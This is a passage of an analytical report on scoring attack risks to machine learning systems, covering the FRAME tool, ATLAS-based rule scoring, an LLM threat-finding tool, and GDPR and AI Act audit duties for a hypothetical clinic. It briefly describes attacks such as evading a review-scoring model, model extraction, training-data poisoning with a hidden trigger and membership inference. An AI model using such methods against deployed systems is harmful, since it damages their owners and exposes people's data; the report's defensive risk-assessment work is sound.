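Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six deployed systems. In the case they describe in most detail, a shopping site uses a model to score product reviews and shows the highest-scoring reviews first. The attacker poses as a buyer and submits reviews. These were the top five attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | Submits different versions of a review and watches where each appears in the list | 5.984 |
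| Evasion with a substitute model | Trains a similar model on public reviews and uses it to write reviews that will score well | 5.593 |
| Slowing the system by trial and error | Times how long reviews take to appear and writes ones that take longer | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system with a substitute model | Uses a similar model to find reviews that take a long time to process | 2.737 |
| Model extraction | Uses the order of the reviews to copy the scoring model | 2.682 |

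One figure in the paper pairs these scores with the wrong attacks, but the order shown here matches the text and a later figure.

The site's staff agreed that evasion was the greatest risk, because fake or misleading reviews would damage the site's credibility. They worried less about delays, which users or administrators would probably notice quickly.

With retraining, FRAME's calculation cuts the two evasion scores to 1.795 and 1.678, and the other three attacks move ahead of them. This new order may be wrong, because if the new success rate replaced the old one, as it should, the score for evasion by trial and error could be as high as 3.0, which would keep it in first place.

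For each system, developers or researchers who worked on it filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning read a description of the system, the chosen attacker and FRAME's results. They discussed each case and filled in one evaluation together.

| System | Top-ranked attack | Score | Experts' accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
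| Review scoring | Evasion | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Email security | Evasion | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Mobile network traffic | Poisoned training data with a hidden trigger | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Product image ranking | Evasion | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Satellite communication | Evasion | 7.389 | 10/10 |
| Product search | Evasion | 5.984 | 8/10 |

The average accuracy rating was 9/10, and the developers agreed with the ranking in all six cases. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring is more likely to catch an attacker who sends many.

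These results show that the rankings looked reasonable to people who had already seen them. The experts didn't rank the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's rankings, so its scores may have influenced their judgement. They also answered as a group, so the results don't show how much they disagreed. The developers' agreement is even weaker evidence because they supplied the severity ratings. If a developer rates wrong outputs as very severe and FRAME then ranks attacks that cause wrong outputs first, the developer is likely to agree.

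A stronger test would have experts rank the attacks independently, then compare their rankings with FRAME's and with those of a simpler method. Testers could also carry out some of the attacks and check whether those with higher likelihoods succeed more often.

The evaluation covers few threats to personal data. Of the 30 attacks ranked in the top five across the six systems, only six were privacy attacks. Two of these were model extraction, which mainly threatens the company's own secrets, two were membership inference, and two were reconstruction.

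One of these four scores is hard to believe. FRAME gave 6.222 to a reconstruction attack on the email filter in which the attacker sees only whether each email gets through. Scaled feasibility and impact can't exceed 1, so this score requires a success rate of at least 62%. Rebuilding other people's emails from "delivered" or "blocked" results would be extremely difficult, and a published rate that high probably comes from a much easier setting or a loose definition of success. The experts still gave the whole ranking 9/10. They did question a reconstruction attack on the product search model, rating its relevance 2/10, but FRAME had already scored it low, at 1.468.

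### Whose harm the impact score measures

The people who run the system rate the severity of each attack, and in the test they mostly judged it by the harm to their organisation. They considered privacy the least important objective for the image-ranking model but more important for the email filter, partly because the company had to comply with regulations. FRAME also groups model extraction with the privacy attacks, although copying a model can harm its owner without revealing anything about the people in the training data.

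Replacing the product with a simulation wouldn't solve this problem. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) estimates an average loss of about $1.6 million a year for a ransomware attack on a machine learning system. However, like Enríquez's simulation, it measures the organisation's loss.

The clinic could answer FRAME's severity questions from its patients' point of view. The question about membership inference uses a medical record as its example. But if the clinic rates any disclosure of an HIV diagnosis at the maximum of 1, the number of patients exposed no longer affects the impact. The same happens under the car security standard.

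## Scoring by fixed rules from engineering records

FRAME's scores depend on how one person answers 33 questions, and a colleague might answer them differently. Huang and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, designed a method that should give two assessors the same result from the same evidence. They avoid expert weights like those of Bitton and colleagues because each organisation could choose its own. The assessor scores records that engineers already keep, such as access settings, software lists and test logs, and fixed rules turn the scores into a rating. Anyone who doubts a rating can trace it back to the records.

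### From a record to a rating

The rules build on the ATLAS catalogue, which the US non-profit MITRE publishes. It describes ways to attack AI systems ("techniques") and measures against them ("mitigations"), and links each mitigation to the techniques it helps against. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations. ATLAS provides no way to measure how well an organisation has carried out a mitigation, so Huang and colleagues added one:

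1. The assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 with a written rubric. For access to key assets, 0 means no control, 1 means basic control, 2 means access by role with some multi-factor login, and 3 means that people have only the access they need and always use multi-factor login.
2. Software combines the control scores into a strength from 0 to 3 for each mitigation.
3. Rules for each technique turn the mitigation strengths into a feasibility level from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest).
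4. The organisation sets an impact level from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe) for each technique.
5. The results show both levels, with links to the rule, the scores and the records behind them.

A control with no record scores 0, so if the clinic uses multi-factor login but can't produce evidence of it, the clinic's rating will be too pessimistic.

In step 2, each control is either mandatory or compensating:

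mitigation strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory score, strongest compensating score)

Suppose the mandatory controls score 3 and 2, and the compensating controls score 0 and 1. The formula takes the lower mandatory score, 2, and the higher compensating score, 1, so the strength is 1. Despite its name, a compensating control can make up only for another compensating control, not for a weak mandatory one.

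Before step 3, the organisation sorts the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which directly block the attack, and optional ones, which add further protection.

### The clinic's model store

Threat B, reconstruction from the model file, starts with someone getting hold of the file. Unlike FRAME's map, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes ordinary theft of AI files and data, under the name "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". Suppose the clinic chooses two core mitigations against it, limits on access to the model store and encryption of the file, and one optional mitigation, an access log. Each depends on a single control. The choice of mitigations and the scores are invented, but the rule follows Huang and colleagues' template:

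- If access = 0 or encryption = 0, feasibility is 3.
- Otherwise, if access = 1 or encryption = 1 or log = 0, feasibility is 2.
- Otherwise, if access = 2 or encryption = 2 or log = 1, feasibility is 1.
- Otherwise, feasibility is 0.

| Model store | Access | Encryption | Log | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all staff | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Protected by a basic password | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
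| Open only to two engineers with multi-factor login | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same access, with end-to-end encryption, keys in secure hardware and a central log | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

An auditor could trace the open store's feasibility rating of 3 to its access score of 0, and that score to the storage settings. After the clinic tightens access, it has to improve both the encryption and the log to bring the rating down to 0. Improving only one would leave it at 1.

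Threat C, theft of the training table, falls under the same ATLAS technique. The clinic would have to apply the rule separately to the table and the model file, or the two threats would share a single rating. Even then, the file's rating would cover only its theft, not how well a thief could reconstruct patient records from it.

### What the proofs cover

Fifteen controls with four levels each have more than a billion possible combinations of scores. Huang and colleagues therefore used a solver, a program that uses logic to search for any combination that would violate a stated property. They ran 302 searches to test four properties and found no violations.

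| Property | What it guarantees | Fault it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Every strength and feasibility level is 0, 1, 2 or 3 | A feasibility of 4 |
| Total | Every combination of scores gets a feasibility level | An unusual system with no rating |
| Consistently ordered | The highest level whose rule applies is always the result | A rating of 1 when the rule for 3 also applies |
| Monotone | A better control score never raises feasibility | A stronger login check that makes a rating worse |

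FRAME lacks the last property. In the clinic's example, a control against membership inference raised the calculated likelihood of reconstruction.

The proofs show that the rules are logically sound, but not that they match real attacks. For extraction through a model's interface, Huang and colleagues suggest access control and query limits as core mitigations, with monitoring as an optional one. If the clinic applied this to Threat A, membership inference by a partner's employee, it could score 3 for both core mitigations and 2 for monitoring, which gives a feasibility of 0. But the employee has a valid login, and MITRE warns that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests, such as this one. Hiding the model's confidence scores would help more, but it wouldn't affect the rating unless the clinic added it to the rule.

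One technique can also cover several attacks. MITRE's *Infer Training Data Membership* includes attacks with and without shadow models, as well as attempts to learn general characteristics of the training data. These would all get the same feasibility level, although some are much harder than others.

A solver also cannot check what a score means. In Huang and colleagues' rubric, the score for accepting untrusted input runs from 0 for "closed" to 3 for "fully open", so a higher score means less protection. This control was not among the 15 in their tests. An organisation that added it without reversing the scale would get a better rating for accepting untrusted input more freely, and the proof of monotonicity would still hold.

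### Tests on five open-source projects

KServe, vLLM and TorchServe are tools for running models, Ultralytics is a computer vision project, and Cassava Example is a demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. Huang and colleagues scored only 15 of their 62 controls, because a public code repository contains little evidence of how an organisation operates, but those 15 were enough to rate 54 techniques. The team had no information about how anyone used the projects, so they set every impact level to 2.

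Their summary index multiplies feasibility by impact for each technique and adds up the results, so its maximum is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They calculated it with the scores they found, then again as if eight controls, including fixed software versions, vulnerability scanning and an incident plan, had been raised to 3.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at 3, before and after | Techniques at 0, before and after |
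|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 | 2, 9 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 | 0, 9 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 | 0, 9 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 | 0, 9 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 | 0, 9 |

KServe improved only because seven techniques moved from 1 to 0, which cut the index by 7 × 2 = 14. These seven attacks were already fairly hard, and the 19 easiest stayed as easy as before. All five projects ended with nine techniques at 0, probably because those nine depend only on the eight controls that Huang and colleagues had raised to the same level in every project.

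The worst case, meaning the highest product of feasibility and impact for any technique, stayed at 3 × 2 = 6 in every project. The eight controls didn't include access limits, query limits or abuse detection. If a core mitigation needed one of these and it was missing, the mitigation's strength stayed at 0 and the technique's feasibility stayed at 3. Good general security practice therefore can't remove the easiest attacks without the specific measures that block them. The method also doesn't help an organisation decide where to start, since Cassava Example still has 43 techniques tied for first place.

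Huang and colleagues also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatically generated list of software components and an automated security scan of the code. In each project, one technique moved from 1 to 0, which lowers KServe's index from 198 to 196. The effect is small, but anyone can inspect the files that produced it.

Comparisons between projects are less reliable. Ultralytics scored at least as well as TorchServe on every control that applied to both, yet its index was worse. Five controls didn't apply to Ultralytics, including four that protect an online interface. Since better controls can't raise feasibility, the calculation must have counted at least one of the five as weak or missing. An organisation comparing its own systems should first remove techniques that can't apply to them.

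### Where judgement remains

Two assessors are certain to get the same rating only if they enter the same scores. When a second assessor scored KServe and vLLM, 18 of the 30 scores matched the first assessor's, and all but one of the rest differed by one level. Huang and colleagues expect these small differences to have little effect on the ratings. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher score, and a 0 can set a core mitigation's strength to zero. For vulnerability scanning in KServe, the scores were 0 and 2. If a core mitigation depended on that control alone, feasibility could be 3 for one assessor and 1 for the other.

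The two assessors disagreed most often when a document described a practice but no file proved that engineers followed it. They were supposed to recheck the evidence and, if it was still unclear, keep the lower score. The published ratings use the first assessor's scores throughout, including five that the second assessor had scored lower. The recheck may have supported the first assessor's score in all five cases, but the paper doesn't give the reasons. It also gives no version number for Cassava Example, so another assessor can't be sure of scoring the same files.

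The mapping from mitigations to controls can matter even more. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324, the worst possible result, both before and after the improvements. When any one control was enough, the improvements cut the index by 10% to 23%, compared with 7% to 18% under the original mapping. They suggest testing a mapping on a few typical projects. If more than about 90% of techniques come out at level 3 for most of those projects, the mapping is too strict to be useful.

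Someone also has to decide which mitigations are core and how severe each impact would be. Huang and colleagues' examples of a severe impact are a long outage, a large-scale integrity failure and a systemic loss of trust. Disclosing one patient's HIV diagnosis fits better under "major", one level lower, which includes "material" harm to confidentiality. For a DPIA, the clinic would have to rewrite the scale around harm to patients. Huang and colleagues recommend recording a range and reporting the higher end if people disagree about a level.

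They store all these choices in a signed file with a version number and a change log. A reviewer can see the choices and recalculate the ratings with different ones, though recording the choices doesn't make them correct.

The catalogue also changes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that one project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Huang and colleagues used the version from November 2025. If the clinic kept that version, its ratings would stay comparable over time but would miss newer attacks, whereas updating could raise its index simply because the list had grown. The clinic could rate the same system once under both versions to separate the effect of the new list from any change in the system's security.

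### Feasibility without probability

Huang and colleagues chose not to estimate how often attacks happen. They assume that the attacker already has some kind of access, for instance as an employee or a user of the interface, and can keep trying. This spares assessors from guessing at motives, which makes the ratings easier to repeat. But the GDPR requires the clinic to consider likelihood, and an attack with a feasibility of 3 could happen every week or never be tried.

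The clinic could use the feasibility level to support its own estimate, then add its measured success rate and a judgement of how many people will try. The final likelihood would be only as repeatable as that judgement.

ATLAS contains some evidence about real use that the rules don't use. Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques a "maturity" label, which describes how much evidence there is of their use. It labels membership inference "Feasible", meaning that it has worked in research, not that it is easy. It labels ordinary theft "Realized" and links it to an incident in December 2022, when a malicious software package copied files from the computers of people who installed it. This gives some reason to doubt the clinic's original assumption that more people attempt membership inference than theft, but not a strong one, because membership inference is easier to miss.

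### Finding threats with a language model

Rules based on ATLAS can't rate threats that the catalogue leaves out, such as patients not knowing how the clinic uses their data. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for a wider range of privacy threats. The assessor describes each flow of data through a system, such as images going from a camera to a database. For each flow, software retrieves the seven most relevant passages from two collections. One covers LINDDUN, an established list of seven kinds of privacy threat, and the other, based on about 30 publications, covers attacks on AI models. The language model uses these passages to list possible threats, with a reason for each. It doesn't rate likelihood or severity, so the assessor still has to rank the threats.

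The results are harder to repeat than those of fixed rules. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and Savaliya and colleagues used a setting that allows this (a "temperature" of 0.7), so the same description can produce different lists. They report no repeat runs, but they compared two models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, on a face recognition system and a self-driving system. The models' outputs matched on whether a threat was present in 78% of cases for face recognition and 71.5% for self-driving. For face recognition, GPT-OSS identified nine kinds of attack on AI models and Llama identified five.

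Even these agreement rates may be too high. To match threats that were worded differently, the software merged two names if more than a fifth of the distinct words across the two names appeared in both. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" share two of their four distinct words, so the software would merge them, although they are different attacks. Agreement also wouldn't prove the models right, and Savaliya and colleagues had no expert-checked list of threats to compare them with.

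The clinic could still use PriMod4AI to find gaps in its own list of threats. It would need to run the model several times, have someone who knows the system check the combined list, and save the approved version so that every assessor rates the same threats.

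## Risk scores as audit evidence under the GDPR and the AI Act

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prescribes a method for scoring risks. A risk score that two assessors can reproduce is useful in an audit only if it supports something the organisation has to prove. The GDPR requires the clinic to show that its safeguards match the risks to its patients. For some systems, the AI Act adds duties to manage risks, resist attacks, keep technical records and assess effects on fundamental rights.

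### A system's legal class and its risk score

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes: prohibited uses such as social scoring, high-risk uses, uses with transparency duties such as chatbots, and uses with few or no duties. High-risk systems include certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems for sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III).

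The clinic's model probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list appointment planning. Yet the EDPS matrix rated the theft of its training table "Very high". If a public health service ran the clinic and used the predictions to take patients off a treatment programme, that use would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that help public authorities decide who receives healthcare services. The model, the data and the scores for the three threats would not change.

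The public clinic's system would remain high-risk even if its risk scores were lower. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but only if they play a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task. It never exempts a system that profiles people, as the clinic's does.

Canada's federal government bases a project's duties on its risk score. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the team behind every federal project that automates decisions about people must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers determine the project's level, from I to IV, and a Level IV system needs external peer review and yearly recertification.

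An auditor who reads "high risk" in an EU document should check whether it means a class under the AI Act, the GDPR's condition for a DPIA, or one cell of a risk matrix.

### What the AI Act requires

A risk score could help meet four of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The public clinic is both a "provider", because it develops the system, and a "deployer", because it uses it.

| Provision | Who must comply | How a risk score could help |
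|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Providers | Compare threats and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Providers | Link each rating to its tests and reasons |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers | Show that defences address the most feasible attacks |
| Article 27: FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems | Describe the risks to people affected by the system's use |

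Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks, estimate those that could arise from normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures to address them and test the system. Threat A, membership inference by a partner's employee, is reasonably foreseeable misuse because the employee uses ordinary access for a forbidden purpose.

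The provider must also judge that the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A ranking can't show that a risk is acceptable, because even the lowest risk on the list may be too high. Tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. For Threat A, the clinic could set a maximum true positive rate at a stated false positive rate.

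Article 15 is harder to apply to privacy attacks because it requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Membership inference alters none of these, and the partner's employee is authorised to use the system. But the same paragraph lists "confidentiality attacks" among the weaknesses that a provider must address where appropriate, so the clinic should assume that Threats A and B are covered.

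*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas machine learning research mostly studies models. A low success rate for membership inference would therefore be only part of the clinic's evidence, which also has to cover the interface and the storage. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act requires "consistent" performance throughout the "lifecycle" but defines neither term. A provider can't tell from the text how often it must repeat a test.

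A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is about the people a system's use affects. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, list its inputs, including how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups it will affect. The deployer then describes the specific risks of harm to those groups, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs.

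Pandit and Rintamäki found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses they identified in Annex III require a DPIA, and the other three may require one. Most deployers will therefore have a DPIA to build on, but the clinic can't simply copy its ranking of Threats A, B and C into the FRIA. Membership inference could expose a patient who left years ago, even if the model never makes a prediction about them. The FRIA must also cover a different harm, such as a current patient losing treatment because of a wrong prediction.

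The technical documentation contains the evidence for these claims. A table of final scores would not be enough, because Annex IV of the AI Act requires descriptions of the risk management system and the cybersecurity measures, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

### Dates and the 2026 amendments

None of these four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It names the late preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which give these dates:

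| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties begin for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties begin for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore run an old Annex III system for years without an Article 9 assessment. The GDPR has no such exemption, and the clinic needs its DPIA now.

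The amendments also make evidence easier to reuse. A deployer can copy or cite the relevant parts of its DPIA in the FRIA, and the EU's AI Office must design its FRIA questionnaire to allow this. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for technical documentation.

Some systems will be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. This could help a company that sells prediction software to clinics, but it wouldn't replace the clinic's own assessment of the harm to patients.

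### Standards without risk levels

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standards on risk management and cybersecurity are still drafts.

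The risk management draft, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, adds that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft doesn't specify acceptable levels, so the clinic would still have to choose and defend its own limit for Threat A.

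DIN also notes that the draft isn't meant for risks to organisations, so a provider that scored severity by its own losses, as Enríquez's simulation does, would be measuring the wrong risk. DIN held a public enquiry on the German and English text from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, may be more useful for judging controls. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as covering confidentiality attacks and giving objective criteria for whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. These criteria could help the clinic justify a lower rating after it hides the model's confidence scores. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

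To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, decided that a draft can skip the final vote if its enquiry is positive. They will address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first version could therefore contain a weakness that a commenter pointed out, and providers who follow it would still benefit from the presumption of conformity once it is harmonised. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made.

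### The Catalan template

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) points out that the AI Act doesn't say how to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Its network of data protection officers, DPD en xarxa, therefore developed a method with the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero and tested it on five real systems. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) reports that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted the method.

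DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in one 64-page form. The organisation describes the project once, including whether less intrusive methods, such as artificial data, could give the same results. It then completes a DPIA, which has a separate section on data security, and a FRIA.

The FRIA rates the harm to each affected right in seven steps:

1. Rate the probability of the harm.
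2. Rate exposure, meaning how much of the affected group could suffer it.
3. Combine these two ratings into a likelihood.
4. Rate the gravity of the harm.
5. Rate the effort needed to overcome and reverse it.
6. Combine gravity and effort into a severity.
7. Combine likelihood and severity into an overall risk.

Exposure is the most useful addition for the clinic. Barberá's method counts the number of people under severity, where it makes no difference because an HIV diagnosis already gets the top rating. Here the number of people affects likelihood, so it can still separate two threats of equal severity.

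Under the clinic's original percentages, 4% of clinics suffer a successful membership inference attack in a year and 3.6% suffer a theft. The attack exposes one patient out of 10,000, so an average patient's chance of exposure is 0.04 × 1/10,000, or four in a million. A theft exposes every patient, so each patient's chance is 3.6%, 9,000 times as high. But averages suit theft better than targeted attacks, because a patient who works with the partner's employee faces a much higher chance than four in a million.

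The template doesn't have a separate field for attack feasibility. The clinic could enter its estimates like this:

| Estimate | Data security part | Fundamental rights part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone tries, feasibility and success | Initial probability | Probability |
| Number of patients exposed | Impact | Exposure |
| What the attacker learns | Impact | Gravity |
| Whether the patient can recover from the harm | Impact | Effort |

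The clinic shouldn't copy a feasibility rating, such as Threat A's "High" under the car security standard, straight into the probability field, because feasibility is only one input to probability. It should keep the separate estimates in an annex, because an auditor can't tell from a single word in the probability field which of them changed.

The same threat can also appear in both parts of the form. If the security team rates the theft's probability as low and the rights team rates it as high, the clinic needs to explain or correct the difference. The effect of controls also needs checking, because the security part records residual probability and residual impact separately. Encryption that only makes theft harder should lower the residual probability but not the residual impact.

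### How regulators examine an assessment

Regulators sometimes see an assessment before a product's launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its work on AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies can voluntarily discuss a product with the DPC's supervision staff before they start processing data, so the regulator can influence the design. The DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and distinguishes it from a formal inquiry. It reports a significant increase in discussions about AI, partly because of generative AI.

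These discussions cover more than attacks. The Commission groups its observations on AI under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children, and automated decisions. Security has no separate heading, although it may come up under the others. The Commission also devotes a chapter to good documentation and common pitfalls.

Missing documentation can delay a product launch. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not seen a DPIA. Google released Bard there the following month.

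Snap offered its chatbot, My AI, to paying Snapchat users in February 2023 and to all users in April. In October, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap's assessment didn't adequately cover the risks of generative AI, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot in the UK until it had a proper assessment.

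Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO what it had done to reduce the risks. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law, and said it would keep monitoring the chatbot.

The outcome of the case depended on which risks and which people Snap had considered. A more precise formula wouldn't have fixed an assessment that contained too little about teenagers. The closest equivalent for the clinic would be an assessment that covered its patients in general but left out the few teenagers, whose unusual records are easier to identify.

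The law requires a DPIA before processing begins, so the clinic shouldn't conclude that it can safely finish its own after launch. The ICO's decision also doesn't bind EU regulators, because the UK has its own version of the GDPR.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to know what a risk score covers. A "medium" score for membership inference could describe an attack on the model file or through the interface, by an employee with one query or a specialist with a hundred shadow models. A usable record includes the model version, the attacker, their access, the data they already have and the period the likelihood covers.

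Deciding what an audit should cover is also difficult in practice. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit of its AI. They reported in 2022 that the main difficulties included defining the audit's scope, applying the same standards across a decentralised company and measuring actual outcomes. The audit covered governance in one large company, so it provides little evidence about how accurate attack scores are, but auditors can't check a score if nobody has agreed which systems the audit includes.

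Every input also needs its own evidence. Here is what the clinic could show for Threat A, using its invented figures:

| Input | Value | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries within a year | 50% | None | The clinic has not searched its query logs |
| The attack is feasible for that person | 80% | List of partner accounts and the data each can see | The list doesn't show who could train shadow models |
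| The attack succeeds | 5% of members, with 0.1% false positives | Dated test report, code and model version | The test used LiRA, which few employees could run |
| Severity | 4 out of 10 | Written reasons | Nobody has asked patients |

The success rate is the best documented figure, but the final score depends just as heavily on the 50%, which is a guess. An auditor who checked only the test report would miss this. The clinic should label the 50% as a guess and show how the ranking changes if it is wrong. With the measured success rate, Threats A and B tie if 30% of clinics face a membership inference attempt, rather than 15% as before.

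The EDPB describes its template as a way to record the most important results and "a minimum amount of information", so it doesn't require this much detail. The clinic can keep the test reports and calculations separately, as long as the DPIA gives their location.

To check repeatability, a second assessor should rate the threats from the same records without seeing the first result. Huang and colleagues' test showed how often two assessors can disagree. The auditor can check an attack test by rerunning the saved code on the same model and seeing whether the success rate falls within the stated uncertainty. If the success rate changes a lot when the tester picks different members and non-members, the clinic should report a range.

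A repeatable score can still be wrong, and the people who built the system have reasons not to look closely for errors. The AI Act doesn't guarantee an outside check, since providers of most Annex III systems, including the one at the public clinic, assess their own compliance. Under the amended Act, outside assessors can qualify to assess Annex I products but, among Annex III systems, only biometric ones.

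Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can later get the records through the authority that supervises the AI system. These bodies could compare the clinic's AI Act file with its DPIA and ask why the same threat has different ratings.

The clinic could also pay an outside tester to attack the model. The contract should let the tester choose the attack and report bad results to the clinic's management, because a tester limited to the clinic's preferred attack adds little independence. For threats that need no special skills, an employee from another department would be cheaper.

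The assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021 shows how to put these pieces together. It covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, one of which is data protection. For each aspect, the organisation:

1. rates how much protection the system needs
2. analyses the risks and sets objectives
3. defines criteria for meeting them
4. documents its measures
5. argues in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable

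It then considers conflicts between the aspects. If the clinic trains its model with added noise, for instance, membership inference may succeed less often, but wrong predictions could leave more patients without treatment, which a privacy score alone would not show.

This structure lets an auditor test the reasoning from the objective to the measure. However, the organisation chooses many of the criteria, so a well-documented assessment can still rest on weak ones. Irigoyen and colleagues found that current approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or limited to one field, and that few have been tested broadly in different organisations.

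Scores also go out of date, so the clinic should repeat the relevant part of its assessment when it retrains the model, gives a partner new access or learns of a better attack. The GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to update a FRIA that is no longer current. If only the model changes, the clinic must retest membership inference but may be able to keep its evidence about storage. It should keep old versions of the assessment so that an auditor can see whether a rating fell because of a new control or a change in the scale.

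### Can harm to rights go on a scale?

The tension between quantities and qualitative judgement that the KIT project starts from is also an objection to the Catalan tables. Disclosing an HIV diagnosis affects a patient's privacy, while losing a place on a treatment programme affects their health. If the clinic rates both as "high", it suggests they are equally bad, but the harms have no common unit, and two patients could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

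A second problem is that multiplying severity by likelihood can give a small chance of a grave harm the same score as a large chance of a slight one. Yet rights are supposed to protect individuals from being outweighed in this kind of calculation. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. An organisation can't meet those conditions by showing that few people will be harmed.

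This objection is strongest when the organisation itself interferes with a right. If the clinic had no lawful reason to train on patients' records, the training would be unlawful however low the risk score. The clinic should settle questions of lawfulness before scoring any risks, which is one reason a DPIA assesses necessity separately from risk.

It is weaker for theft and other attacks. A clinic can't reduce their likelihood to zero, so it has to decide how much protection is enough and what to fix first. A clinic that encrypts its training table this year and hides its confidence scores next year has already ranked one harm above another. Refusing to rate the harms wouldn't avoid that choice, but it would make the choice harder for patients and regulators to see.

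Written ratings at least give people something specific to challenge. A patient group could accept the clinic's estimate of how often membership inference works but dispute its view that a patient can recover from having a diagnosis disclosed. This is easier if the ratings aren't combined into one score. Pandit and Rintamäki describe one proposal that represents severity with several measures and another that calculates a FRIA score using a numerical matrix for each right. The first is easier to challenge, because readers can't tell from a single number which judgement produced it.

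Someone still has to be able to see the ratings, but the GDPR doesn't require the clinic to publish its DPIA. The AI Act requires public authorities that deploy high-risk systems to register summaries of their FRIA and DPIA in an EU database, though a summary may leave out the ratings for each right. The public clinic could publish those ratings and its reasons for them, removing only details that would help an attacker.

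The clinic could also involve patients before the ratings are final. The Catalan authority recommends a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management, but these specialists may not know what it is like to have an HIV diagnosis disclosed at work. If patients and staff disagree about how serious a harm is, the clinic should record both views and explain which one it used.
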